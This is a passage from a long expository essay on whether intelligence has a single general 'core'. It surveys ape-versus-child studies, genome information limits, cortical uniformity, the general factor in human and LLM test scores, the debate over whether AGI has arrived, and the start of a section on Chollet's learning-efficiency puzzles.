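*Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested two explanations of how human intelligence differs from that of other apes. If people are cleverer in general, young children should beat apes at every kind of task. If people are mainly better at learning from one another, young children should excel at social tasks and gain their other advantages later, as they learn from adults. The study gave the same 16 tasks to 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Ten tasks tested understanding of space, quantities and causes, and six tested understanding of others' actions, signals and intentions.

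| Correct responses | Children | Chimpanzees | Orangutans |
|---|---|---|---|
| All physical tasks | 68% | 68% | 59% |
| Using a stick to get a reward | 23% | 74% | 38% |
| Finding a reward from the noise it makes | 85% | 61% | 56% |
| All social tasks | 74% | 36% | 33% |
| Copying a demonstrated solution | 86% | 10% | 7% |
| Grasping what someone was trying to do | 85% | 59% | 56% |

The children and chimpanzees did equally well on the physical tasks, but the children were about twice as successful on the social ones. This is good evidence that human toddlers have an unusual talent for learning from people. It is weaker evidence against a general advantage, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average. A two-year-old who already matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee on physical tasks may also learn about physical things much faster.

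Herrmann and colleagues also mention that people may be distinctive in their ability to reason about hidden causes in general, with other people's thoughts as a special case. The children did better than both ape species on the three causal tasks that required a judgement before acting, which fits this interpretation. A general ability to reason about hidden causes would be a broader mechanism than a talent for social learning, and closer to what believers in a core have in mind.

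Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, credits culture with most human achievement. *What Makes Us Smart?* (2023), which he wrote with Michael Muthukrishna, attributes human brilliance to "the sharing of information in communities" rather than innate brainpower. Henrich's favourite examples include European explorers who starved in places where the local people lived well. The explorers had human brains and often good educations, but they did not know how to find or prepare the local food and could not work it out in time.

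Archaeology also suggests that brains alone don't produce civilisation. The hunter-gatherers who reached central Europe more than 40,000 years ago made sequences of signs. *Humans 40,000 y ago developed a system of conventional signs* estimates that producing them took about as much information capacity as producing the earliest protocuneiform, a forerunner of Mesopotamian writing that is little more than 5,000 years old. If humans already had the ability, much of the later progress must have come from larger populations, better institutions and accumulated knowledge.

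But culture cannot be the whole explanation, because apes raised in a human culture do not become human. *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* (Cantlon and Piantadosi, 2024) describes a project in which researchers trained a child and a bonobo from the age of three months to communicate with a keyboard of symbols. Over nine months of testing, the child's average utterance grew from 1.91 to 3.19 units of meaning, while the bonobo's stayed at about 1.15. The bonobo understood much more than it produced, and could use word order to distinguish two requests that contained the same words. But it had trouble with longer requests that joined two objects, such as one to give Kelly both the peas and the sweet potatoes.

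Children can also go beyond the culture they receive. When deaf children in Nicaragua came together in new schools from the late 1970s, they developed a grammatical sign language that no adult had taught them. Something about the individual human brain makes culture possible, and the cultural explanation is incomplete without an account of it.

Ngo's answer is the set of small adaptations. He predicts that chimpanzees with human-like motivation and a human upbringing could do many manual jobs, and perhaps operate machinery. He also expects that a species with a chimpanzee's general intelligence would do science better than humans if it had evolved to do abstract research as chimpanzees evolved to live in forests. Nobody can run these experiments, and he admits that results from chimpanzees raised in human families are very uncertain. Yudkowsky replied that he did have a detailed picture of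 what systems like GPT-3 lacked. He withheld it, saying that publishing a correct list would be dangerous, so others cannot evaluate it.

### More capacity without a new mechanism

Cantlon and Piantadosi think that human minds differ from those of other animals in having much more information capacity, not in having a special cognitive mechanism. Information capacity is the amount of information per unit of time that a mind can store and pass between its parts. They reject what they call "silver bullet" theories, which treat one ability, such as language or understanding other minds, as the source of all the others. A theory based on grammar would not explain mathematics or toolmaking. It would also be hard to reconcile with the partial success that animals have at nearly every skill thought to be uniquely human. For example, chimpanzees that have learned symbols for "same" and "different"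 can solve simple analogies.

Large differences appear even in tasks with no obvious connection to language or social life. In one, an animal sees three wooden objects and finds food under the odd one out. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while cats and raccoons were still guessing after 4,800. Children aged three to five needed about 200 trials, and six-year-olds fewer than 100. In another task, which involved telling sequences apart, people needed 30 trials to reach 90% accuracy and macaques needed 400.

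A modest increase in capacity can have large effects. A learner that can hold only three items in mind can see AB or ABA but not the repetition in ABAB. Cantlon and Piantadosi tested this with a computer model that looks for the shortest program that could have produced a sequence, an idea close to Solomonoff's. A very short sequence generally has no program shorter than itself, so even an ideal learner can only memorise it. Once the model could hold more than four or five items, it began to find rules that it could apply to longer sequences.

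Computer science has an old result of the same kind. If a computer's working memory grows more slowly than log(log n), where n is the length of its input, it can recognise only "regular" patterns, which a machine with a fixed number of memory states can check. Patterns with unlimited nesting, such as clauses inside clauses inside clauses, are not regular. With more memory, the same kind of machine can solve problems it could not solve before, without any new principle of computation.

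Carl Shulman, commenting on Ngo's reply, suggested another way for small improvements to add up. Someone who gets each step of an argument right 99% of the time will complete a hundred steps without error only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, this rises to 90%. Shulman was thinking of AI, but the same calculation applies to evolution. A brain that made slightly fewer mistakes could follow much longer chains of reasoning and copy a complicated technique accurately enough to pass it on.

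The anatomy mostly fits the capacity theory. The human cortex is larger than other primates' across most of its regions, and human embryos spend longer producing cortical neurons. *The prefrontal cortex*, a review of the region most involved in planning, finds "a continuum rather than a gap" between its functions in humans and in other primates. But the review also reports that some working-memory operations have moved to a different part of the prefrontal cortex in humans, and that the frontmost area has grown dramatically. Crows and their relatives, whose brains have a very different layout, perform about as well as monkeys on many tests. Cantlon and Piantadosi attribute this to a similar density of neurons.

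This is probably the best current account of what changed, since biologists can count extra neurons. But it does not rule out a better algorithm. A learner with an improved method would also need fewer trials to find the odd object, so we cannot tell from trial counts whether humans have more capacity or use it better. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that information capacity is hard to measure directly. The theory also leaves open whether the common primate mechanism is itself a core. If it is, general intelligence is much older than humanity, and humans are the species in which it became large enough to support science.

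### What the genome can specify

The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, each storing two bits, so it holds at most 6 billion bits, or 750 megabytes. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections through which neurons signal to one another, or about 17,000 for every bit in the genome. Recording just which of about 100 billion neurons each synapse leads to would take around 37 bits per synapse, or 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits in all. That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if all of it described the brain.

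The genome must therefore contain general rules for growing and adjusting a brain. Jacob Cannell, an AI researcher, explains in *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* (2015) that evolution can specify every connection in an animal with a thousand neurons or fewer, but only modules and the rough connections between them in a large brain. The main visual area of the human cortex has about 200 million neurons, but Cannell sees no reason to think it needs more genetic instructions than a smaller area, because growth can repeat the same pattern.

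This calculation correctly shows that the genome cannot list the brain's connections one by one. It does not support the common inference that the rules are few, or that they are the same throughout the brain. Suppose the brain had 50,000 different learning algorithms, each taking 10,000 bits to describe. Together they would need 500 million bits, less than a tenth of the genome. A short set of growth rules can also produce quite specific skills without much learning, as when a newborn foal stands and walks within hours.

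We also can't tell from the number of synapses how much an adult has learned. *Evolution of the human brain* gives the brain's storage capacity as 1.25 × 10¹² bytes, well over a thousand times the capacity of the genome. But Cantlon and Piantadosi cite an estimate of only a billion bits for human memory, which would fit into the genome several times over. Because these estimates differ by a factor of 10,000, it is safer to conclude only that the genome cannot contain the brain's wiring, and to leave open how much built-in knowledge it could contain.

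The argument also gives no reason to think that LLMs lack a core. The code that defines and trains a simple LLM can fit in less than a megabyte, while the weights of a large model take up hundreds of gigabytes. LLMs therefore already have a short recipe that produces an enormous amount of learned structure. That recipe could still be the wrong one, but for reasons other than its length.

### One learning algorithm across the cortex

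Byrnes divides the brain into two systems in *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (last revised in January 2026). In his account, the learning system makes up more than 90% of the brain and includes the cortex, the striatum (which helps to select actions) and the cerebellum (which helps to coordinate movement). Its outputs are useless at first, like those of a neural network with random weights, but improve with experience. The steering system, mainly the brainstem and hypothalamus, works from birth. It handles innate reactions and supplies signals, such as pain and hunger, that guide learning.

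Byrnes thinks every part of the cortex runs roughly the same algorithm, an idea called cortical uniformity. Most of the cortex has about six layers of neurons arranged in a repeating pattern. Where the number of layers changes, it changes gradually, which is easier to explain if the areas run variants of one algorithm than if they run unrelated ones. He expects anyone who fully understood one area to be well on the way to understanding the rest. If the areas are this similar, the obvious explanation for their different functions is that they learned from different inputs.

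He accepts that there are 180 distinguishable areas, which may learn at different rates, have different targets and connect to one another in a complicated innate plan. But he thinks the basic algorithm has to be simple, because humans discovered quantum mechanics, for which evolution cannot have prepared them. He thinks a method based on very broad regularities, such as the fact that things are often made of other things, might eventually lead to such a discovery, but he cannot see how a system full of special-purpose parts would.

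Many scientists disagree with Byrnes. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker believe that the mind contains many evolved modules, each adapted to a particular problem. Others think that evolution gives the cortex useful content before birth, much as pretraining prepares an LLM for later tasks. Byrnes says his confidence comes mainly from how well his assumptions have helped him explain other facts about the brain. That is a reasonable way to choose a research programme, but outsiders cannot easily check how well the assumptions have worked.

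Cannell's account is similar. He defines a universal learning machine by its starting assumptions, reward system and general learning procedure. It learns all its significant mental algorithms from experience. In his view, the cortex is a large set of general-purpose processors, and the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, learn to direct information between them.

The best-known experiments supporting the idea of a uniform cortex involved newborn ferrets. Mriganka Sur's laboratory altered the animals' brains so that signals from the eyes went to the auditory cortex, which normally processes sound. Sharma, Angelucci and Sur reported in 2000 that this region then developed groups of neurons that responded to lines at particular angles, as the visual cortex does. These groups formed a recognisable map, though a less orderly one than in a normal visual cortex.

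Sur and his colleagues also tested whether the ferrets could use these signals. They rewired one side of each ferret's brain and trained the animal, through the normal side, to go to one spout for a light and another for a sound. They then showed it a light that only the rewired side could detect. The ferrets went to the spout for light, so they apparently experienced the signal as sight rather than sound. But their vision was poor, and as Nielsen notes, the behavioural tests measured only very basic aspects of it.

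Studies of blind people provide similar evidence. In 1996, Sadato and colleagues scanned people who had been blind since early in life and found that their visual cortex became active when they read Braille. This activity might be a side effect, so Cohen and colleagues (1997) used magnetic pulses to disrupt the visual cortex during reading. Blind readers made more errors, while sighted people identifying raised letters by touch did not. In 2000, Hamilton and colleagues described a woman, blind from birth, who had been a skilled Braille reader until strokes damaged the visual areas on both sides of her brain. She could still feel the dots normally but could no longer read them.

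These results show that the visual cortex can do useful work without vision, but not that any patch of cortex can learn anything. In *Against cortical reorganisation* (2023), Tamar Makin and John Krakauer argue that famous cases of rewiring, including the ferret experiments, involve areas strengthening abilities and inputs they already had. Seeing lines and feeling dots both require the brain to find patterns in space, so the step from one to the other may be fairly short. The experiments are good evidence that several sensory areas learn in the same way, but weak evidence that this way of learning explains planning or scientific discovery.

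### Specialised regions and face blindness

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, took the ensemble view of the brain. He argued that intelligence comes "from our vast diversity, not from any single, perfect principle", and cited the hundreds of brain regions with different structures and functions. In face blindness, for example, damage to a region on the underside of the brain can leave people unable to recognise their own family by sight, though they still see well and can name ordinary objects. Other people have the condition all their lives without any injury.

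Finding a specialised region in an adult brain doesn't show whether evolution or experience produced it. Literate people also have a small region that responds strongly to written words, in much the same place in everyone, yet writing is too recent for evolution to have produced a module for it. The region probably takes on this job because it already handles fine visual detail and is well connected to language areas. Arcaro and colleagues (2017) raised monkeys that never saw faces, and the monkeys did not develop the usual face regions, although they did develop regions for other things they saw, such as hands. At least some specialised regions evidently need experience to develop.

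Wilmer and colleagues (2010) gave twins a test of face recognition and found that scores had a correlation of 0.70 between identical twins but only 0.29 between fraternal twins. Scores were only weakly correlated with memory for words or abstract pictures. Some people thus seem to inherit a talent specifically for faces, which is some evidence against the view that the genome supplies only a general learner. But faces have been important to primates for millions of years, so evolution may well have given us special help with them and none with newer skills such as algebra.

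Still, the evidence from reading and from the monkeys suggests that a common learning process builds much of the adult brain's specialised machinery. This fits the idea of a "universally adaptable agent" better than that of a fixed collection of evolved tools. How much the common process depends on innate adaptations is an open question, especially outside the senses.

### From brains to machines

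If humans overtook chimpanzees mainly because their brains grew, the history of our species resembles that of LLMs, in which developers enlarged a general learner and new abilities appeared. Cantlon and Piantadosi make this comparison, noting that general methods with more computing power overtook hand-designed ones in chess, speech recognition and computer vision. The comparison supports the layered view, but it does not establish that enlarging an LLM will have the same results, because the primate learner that evolution enlarged may differ from gradient descent in an important way.

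The cultural explanation supports the layered view for another reason. LLMs start with cultural knowledge from their training text that took people thousands of generations to build. Ngo concludes that AI will not get a second sudden gain from culture like the one early humans got when they began to accumulate it. Future systems might still share discoveries with one another much faster than people can, which could greatly speed up progress without anyone having found a missing core.

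If humans did acquire a new algorithm, that supports the core hypothesis, but it doesn't show that LLMs lack the same thing. Byrnes and Cannell, for example, largely agree about the brain but disagree about machine learning. Cannell took the success of deep learning as evidence that simple networks with a general learning rule were a path to AGI, and perhaps the only one. The researcher Beren Millidge, quoted in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, similarly judged that machine learning models have "basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Byrnes thinks the most important secrets are still undiscovered.

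His evidence for this is that nobody can explain what the six layers do, and that existing simulations of them are toys with no practical use. But engineers could have found an equivalent method without understanding the brain, just as they built aeroplanes without fully understanding how birds fly. As long as the cortical algorithm is unknown, nobody can compare it in detail with gradient descent to identify what is missing. It is more useful to compare what people and machines can do, and how much experience each needs to learn it.

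## What breadth of performance across tasks shows

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Someone with a large vocabulary is likely to be better than average at arithmetic, spatial puzzles and remembering lists of numbers. The psychologist Charles Spearman described this pattern in 1904 and proposed a single cause, which he called g, for general intelligence. AI models show the same pattern on their own tests, often more strongly than people do, and the best models perform at expert level in many unrelated fields. A core of general intelligence could explain both facts, but so could many separate abilities.

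### The general factor in people

Psychologists measure the pattern by correlation, which is 0 when two sets of scores have no linear relationship and 1 when they rise and fall exactly together. If three tests each correlate at 0.6 with the other two, and each is rescaled to have a variance of 1, their total variance is 3. Each person's combined score is the sum of their three scores divided by √3, which keeps it on a comparable scale. The variance of the combined score is (3 + 6 × 0.6)/3 = 2.2, so this one number per person captures 2.2/3, or 73%, of the total variance. No other weighting of the three tests captures more. Statisticians call this number the first principal component, and it is the simplest version of the general factor. If the tests were unrelated, it would capture only a third of the variance.

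In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer (2026) writes that a general factor usually explains 40–60% of the variance in people's test scores. In a set of ten tests, that corresponds to typical correlations between tests of about 0.33 to 0.56. The factor predicts how people do at school and at work. It is also stable across sets of tests, since the general factors psychologists extract from two independently built sets correlate above 0.95.

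Krakauer distinguishes the general factor as a statistical summary, which hardly anyone disputes, from the claim that a single capacity in the mind causes it. Spearman thought of that capacity as a kind of mental energy, and later researchers have suggested the speed of neurons or a particular network of brain regions.

### How separate abilities produce a general factor

In 1916 Godfrey Thomson, a critic of Spearman, showed that the correlations do not require a common cause. Suppose the mind contains 1,000 small, independent abilities, so having one makes a person no more likely to have another. Each test draws on a random 600 of them, and a person's score is the number of those 600 they have. Any two tests share about 360 abilities, because the second test uses about 60% of the abilities that the first test uses. The correlation between the scores is the shared fraction, 360/600, or 0.6.

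Three such tests have the same correlations as the tests in the earlier example, so their first factor also accounts for 73% of the variance. People who score highly on this factor just happen to have more of the 1,000 abilities. The model also reproduces the agreement between independent sets of tests. If two psychologists each wrote 15 tests of this kind without consulting each other, people's average scores on the two sets would correlate at about 0.96.

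In Thomson's model, tests that each drew on only 10% of the mind's abilities would correlate at 0.1. For tests to correlate at 0.6, each has to use more than half of those abilities. If the human mind fits this model, most of its abilities must serve many different tasks, rather than each subject having its own module.

Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed another rival explanation, mutualism, in 2006. On this account, abilities may start out unrelated but help one another grow. A child with a good vocabulary finds reading easier, so she reads more and picks up facts that make the next science lesson easier. After years of this, children's scores in different subjects are correlated, even though there was no general ability at the start.

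Another, simpler reason not to treat g as a sign of a core is that g measures differences between people. If everyone had the same core and it worked equally well in all of them, it would not make anyone score higher than anyone else, so the correlations would not reveal it. Having two legs is essential for running, but it doesn't explain why some runners are faster. Conversely, anything that affects the whole brain, such as childhood nutrition, could create a general factor even if the brain consisted of many unrelated modules. A believer in a core can therefore reject Spearman's explanation of g, and a supporter of the ensemble view can accept that g exists.

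### General factors in AI benchmark scores

To repeat the analysis on AI, researchers treat each model as a person and each benchmark, a standard set of tasks with known answers, as a test. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Ryan Kearns, 2026) reviews the early attempts. In 2023, Ryan Burnell and colleagues analysed 29 models on 34 tasks and found three related factors, which they called comprehension, language modelling and reasoning, but the statistical fit was poor. In 2024, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, which left 591. They first tried to group the tests by the broad abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, such as fluid reasoning and quantitative knowledge, but could not get an acceptable fit. A statistical model with one general factor and one smaller factor did fit.

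Also in 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues found that one component explained most of the variation among 77 models, and three components explained nearly all of it. With these components, they could use weaker models' results to predict how stronger models would do on complicated tasks. This is good evidence that the components capture something real about the models, though it doesn't show what that is.

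Newer studies also support a single factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) finds one on which all ten of its benchmarks depend strongly. It treats this partly as a criticism of the benchmarks, since many of them may measure the same thing. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) finds one too, along with a few links between particular tests that the factor doesn't explain. For example, scores on a general-knowledge test and a school mathematics test are more closely related than the factor predicts, probably because the first includes some science and mathematics questions.

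| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Variance explained by the first factor or component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac, 2024 | 591 | 12 | 66% |
| Ruan and colleagues, 2024 | 77 | 7 | about 80% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation*, 2026 | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Krakauer, 2026 | 19 | 5 | 90% |

The percentages are only roughly comparable, because the studies use different statistical methods and different tests.

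Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines 39 benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The method, described in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), gives each model a single capability score and places each benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, so that models tested on different benchmarks can be compared. Any set of scores can be put on one scale, so the index is evidence of a general capability only if it predicts the scores well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports that the scores predicted from a model's position on the scale match its real scores very well. The main remaining pattern, the "Claudiness" of the title, distinguishes Anthropic's Claude models from the rest.

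In a separate analysis of 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between model rankings on different benchmarks. The median was 0.79 within a category and 0.68 across categories, so a model's rank in one field predicts its rank in an unrelated field almost as well as in a related one. This would be surprising if skills in each field improved independently.

### The effect of scale

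But the skills may improve together without having anything in common. Developers usually train larger models with more data and computing power, which improves all of the models' skills. Suppose somebody tested a hundred computers, from a 1995 desktop to a new server, on sorting lists, compressing video and playing chess. The faster machines would do better on all three tasks, so the results would have a large general factor. But that factor would mostly measure processor speed, and the three programs might share no important method.

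In the three-test example, if scale accounts for 60% of the variance in each score and the remaining 40% is uncorrelated across tests, every pair of tests correlates at 0.6. The first factor again accounts for 73% of the variance. A common capacity, Thomson's overlapping abilities and differences in scale can all produce the same table of correlations, so researchers need information beyond the table, such as each model's size or age, to tell them apart.

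Kearns took scores on 19 reasoning tasks from a leaderboard of several thousand openly available models and found an average correlation between tasks of 0.64. When he removed the part of each score that the number of weights predicts, the average fell to 0.48. Model size explains some of the correlation, but much of it remains. Some of the rest may also reflect scale, because two models of the same size can differ greatly in the amount and quality of their training data.

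A model's age has a similar effect. Epoch AI warns that benchmark scores will correlate more strongly when the models span a long period, since models released years apart "differ on almost any task". In Krakauer's sample, release date alone accounts for 47% to 72% of the variance in each of the five benchmarks. When he removed the time trend, the first component's share fell from 90% to 77%. That is still large, but models released in the same month can also differ a lot in size.

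The number of factors is less certain than their existence. In Kearns's first analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the tasks shared. In his preferred analysis, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%. He attributes the single factor to model size, which his preferred method takes into account. But he had also changed how he scaled the scores, stretching out differences near 0% and 100%. When he changed only the scaling, without accounting for size, he got almost the same split, 41% and 37%. So the two factors came from the scaling, and whether LLMs appear to have one general ability or two can evidently depend on this technical choice.

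Krakauer argues that the general factor peaked and is now breaking up as developers specialise. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 80% in the next group and 64% among models from late 2024 onwards. This is weak evidence because the last group contains only four models, which he acknowledges is too few for a firm conclusion. By then, good models were also close to full marks on several of these tests, and differences between scores near the maximum are mostly noise.

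Krakauer also reports that seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks become negative once he removes the general factor, which he takes as a sign of hidden specialised abilities. Removing the factor would produce most of this pattern by arithmetic alone. When all the tests count about equally towards the factor, removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero, so a model that is above its own average on one test has to be below it on others. Five remainders of equal variance would correlate at −0.25 on average even with no specialisation, and Krakauer found −0.24. The exceptions are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlates positively with advanced science questions, and school arithmetic with writing short programs, so some narrower groups of skills probably exist beneath the general factor.

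These studies show that models which are better at one thing are usually better at most things. The layered view predicts this, because on that view scale and training strengthen machinery that many tasks share. But an ensemble would show the same pattern, because developers train all parts of a model harder at once. The result is also compatible with the missing-core view, on which the general factor measures how much a model has absorbed. That is close to the conclusion of Ilić and Gignac, who thought their results justified speaking of achievement in LLMs rather than intelligence.

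### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

Another argument from breadth compares models with people rather than with one another. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that AGI already exists in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment article in *Nature*. The four, who include philosophers, a linguist and a machine learning specialist, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They require both breadth, meaning ability in many fields, and depth, meaning strong performance within them. They do not require a humanlike way of thinking, nor perfection or mastery of everything, which no person has.

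The argument is an inference to the best explanation. We can't observe other people's understanding directly, so we judge it from what they say and do. No single test is decisive, but as evidence accumulates, intelligence becomes the most reasonable explanation. Chen and colleagues think that in fairness we should apply the same standard to machines, and that we already have much more evidence from LLMs than we normally ask of a person.

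Erika Johnson's summary for the University of California San Diego lists the three levels of evidence they use. The first, basic literacy and the ability to hold a conversation, is roughly what Alan Turing proposed in 1950. The second is expert performance, including gold medals at academic olympiads, doctoral-level problems in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The third is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few humans achieve. They claim only the first two for current models, though AI's mathematical discoveries later in 2026 strengthen the case for the third.

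The first level rests partly on an experiment at the same university. In Turing's test, a judge holds typed conversations and tries to tell the machine from the human. In March 2025, judges took OpenAI's model GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, much more often than they chose the actual humans. The result is impressive, but it also exposes a weakness of the test. A machine can't be more human than a person, so a score above the human one must depend on how human a conversation seems, which is different from how intelligent the speaker is.

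Chen and colleagues answer most objections by pointing to a person or an imaginable being that has the supposed defect and is still intelligent. They compare LLMs' fabrications to people's false memories. To the objection that LLMs have no bodies, they reply that we would consider a disembodied alien that spoke to us by radio intelligent, and that Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not diminish his intelligence. They note that the Oracle of Delphi, like an LLM, acted only when asked. They accept that LLMs need far more data than a child, but argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. To the objection that LLMs have no model of the world, they reply that a world model is just the ability to predict what would happen if things were different, and that LLMs can do this.

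These replies work against anyone who thinks that one such defect rules out intelligence, but less well against the defects in combination, because no human has all of them. The philosopher Daniel Story, commenting under Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, also points out that the definition refers to almost all the cognitive tasks that humans can do, some of which involve controlling a body. It is odd to define general intelligence by comparison with humans and then call the demand for a body a bias in favour of humans.

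The reply about the chess master matters most for the core hypothesis. It is fair if the question is how well somebody plays, but Yudkowsky and Soares would judge generality by how well a system learns, and by that standard a tenfold difference in learning time is the relevant evidence. Chen and colleagues also assume that humans have general intelligence, and set aside the view that nobody has it, which they consider too remote from most discussion of AI. That is reasonable given their question, but it means that their conclusion, if correct, is equally compatible with a core and with an ensemble that happens to cover most of what people do.

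### Behaviour and mechanism

The main criticism of the comment is that nobody can tell from a system's behaviour what produces that behaviour. In the discussion on Daily Nous, the philosopher Tim Maudlin uses the old example of a giant table that lists a good reply to every possible message. A machine that only looked up replies in the table could pass any typed test, but nobody would think it was intelligent.

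No such table could exist. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token messages, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. An LLM is tiny compared with the table, so it must exploit regularities in language and in the world to answer as many questions as it does. Maudlin accepts that the table is impossible but says this doesn't affect the point of principle, and he is right. There are many possibilities between the table and a mind with a core, including Thane Ruthenis's vast collection of templates, and we cannot tell from good answers alone which one an LLM is.

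Maudlin also rejects the charge of bias. An inference to the best explanation should use all the information we have, including where a thing came from. A glance is enough to identify a piece of fruit in a shop, but it wouldn't be if we knew that many people had been working hard to make convincing imitations. Developers train LLMs to imitate human writing, so humanlike writing from an LLM is weaker evidence than the same writing from a stranger. This is a strong objection to the Turing test but a weaker one to the second level of evidence, because a correct solution to a new olympiad problem is correct whether or not its author was imitating somebody.

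*Nature* later published two short replies. In one, *AI and the human mind*, Vannacci (2026) argues that the comparison between people and LLMs is false because only people are black boxes. Intelligence is the only explanation we have for what people do, because we don't know how the human mind works. Engineers built LLMs to predict tokens by statistical optimisation, and Vannacci argues that this known mechanism explains their behaviour without intelligence. On this view, establishing AGI would require showing behaviour that the mechanism could not fully explain.

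This argument is weaker than it looks, because next-token prediction is the task that pretraining rewards, not the method a network learns for doing it. Natural selection similarly rewarded our ancestors for leaving descendants, but human thought still needs further explanation. A worse problem with his test is that no machine could pass it. A machine always does what its mechanism makes it do, so a real AGI would fail simply because we fully understood its mechanism, and people would fail too once neuroscience had fully explained the brain.

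Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus offer better evidence in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a longer version of the other reply. They cite a 1964 experiment in which pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them and could then do so with photographs they had never seen. Even so, few would credit the birds with flexible reasoning about people. In a more recent comparison, people and LLMs often agreed on how reliable various news sources were but used different criteria. When the evidence was thin or mixed, people tended to lower their confidence or decline to judge, while the models usually gave a confident answer even when the material mentioned the uncertainty.

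The difference in confidence shows why mechanism matters in practice. Two systems that agree on ordinary cases can disagree on unusual ones, and a test of ordinary cases will not reveal this. But a different mechanism is not necessarily less general. A core in a machine might work quite differently from whatever humans have, so the finding that LLMs don't judge news as people do does not settle whether they have one.

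### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that both sides are wrong to imagine a ladder with narrow AI at the bottom, humans in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. There are very many goals and environments, and no natural way to decide how much each should count. One formula might give a system a general intelligence of 3.56, and an equally reasonable one might give a very different score. The choice of universal machine creates the same difficulty for the Legg-Hutter score.

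Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect AI to be "strange intelligence", which combines superhuman abilities with errors that hardly any human would make, sometimes within the same field. An image classifier may recognise thousands of objects and then confuse a strawberry with a toy poodle. They argue that such errors don't prove that a system understands nothing, as critics often claim, because people fall for optical illusions, which might look just as ridiculous to a creature that saw through them. Humans are also helpless in most environments, including the deep sea and interstellar space, and cannot calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads.

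They conclude that a few bizarre failures don't rule out general intelligence and that success on a single kind of test doesn't establish it. Their main example of such a test is the IQ test. Skill at its puzzles may go along with a broader set of abilities in humans, but that correlation might not hold in another kind of mind. An LLM with a high IQ score may therefore lack abilities that we would take for granted in a person with the same score.

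Models can be this uneven and still show a strong general factor in their benchmark scores. Suppose one model scores 90% at recalling facts and 20% at reading diagrams, a second scores 94% and 28%, and a third 98% and 36%. The two tests correlate perfectly, yet all three models are much better at recalling facts than at reading diagrams. Correlations show whether the same models come out ahead on every test, not whether a model's abilities are balanced in the way a person's are. Benchmarks also cover only the tasks that somebody thought worth testing, most of which people do at a desk.

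The argument is a good reason to distrust any single number for general intelligence. It is less effective against the core hypothesis, which is about how a system acquires its abilities. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe general intelligence as "not a unified capacity", and cite Howard Gardner's view that humans have a set of more specific talents. But one learning algorithm could produce those talents from uneven experience, just as Byrnes thinks a single algorithm builds the specialised circuits of an adult's cortex.

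### Breadth without an underlying capacity

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose that researchers measure how widely a model succeeds across tasks instead of trying to infer intelligence from its scores. They distinguish three assumptions that people often conflate. Generality is the aim of performing well across many tasks, stability is the belief that some fixed set of tasks represents intelligence, and realism is the belief that a hidden property of the model explains its success. They argue that evaluation needs only generality.

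One simple definition of a model's generality is its average success over all the tasks it might face, weighted by how likely each task is. This average can mislead, because one model may fail only on the hardest problems while another with the same average fails on trivial ones. Plotting success against difficulty shows the difference. A general system succeeds at nearly everything up to some level of difficulty, after which its success rate declines, while successes scattered over easy and hard tasks suggest specialised skills. By this standard, a model that solves olympiad problems but miscounts the objects in a picture is less general than its average suggests.

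But somebody has to decide which tasks are difficult, and the answer differs for a child, who can easily count objects, and a calculator, which can easily multiply ten-digit numbers. If strange intelligence is common, one system's scattered successes might look orderly when tasks are ranked by how hard they are for that system. The definition also depends on a list of tasks and their probabilities, so it still has the weighting problem that Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe. This may not matter much in practice, since a company that wants to automate its office work can list the tasks it cares about.

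Dhar and colleagues are right that broad competence can be defined and measured without assuming that it has a unified cause, so broad competence alone cannot establish that a core exists. It does rule out one strong form of the ensemble view, in which engineers would have to design a separate learning method for each field. Developers use largely the same architecture and training methods for law, medicine, programming and mathematics, and the resulting model does well in all of them. This modestly supports the layered view, because it shows that one general method can produce competence in many fields.

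Broad performance across tasks doesn't show whether training produces a general problem-solver or thousands of separate skills, because the training data are as broad as the tests. High scores in fifty fields would be strong evidence of a general learner if the system had been trained on only three of them. To test models trained on all fifty, researchers need problems that the training data don't cover, and several have tried to design such puzzles.

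## Puzzle tests that try to separate learning from knowledge

François Chollet designed the best-known puzzles of this kind while he was an engineer at Google. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that skill at a task shows little about intelligence, because developers can produce almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns new skills. A chess program that has played a million games will beat a person who has played ten, but the person has probably learned much more from each game.

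### Chollet's definition

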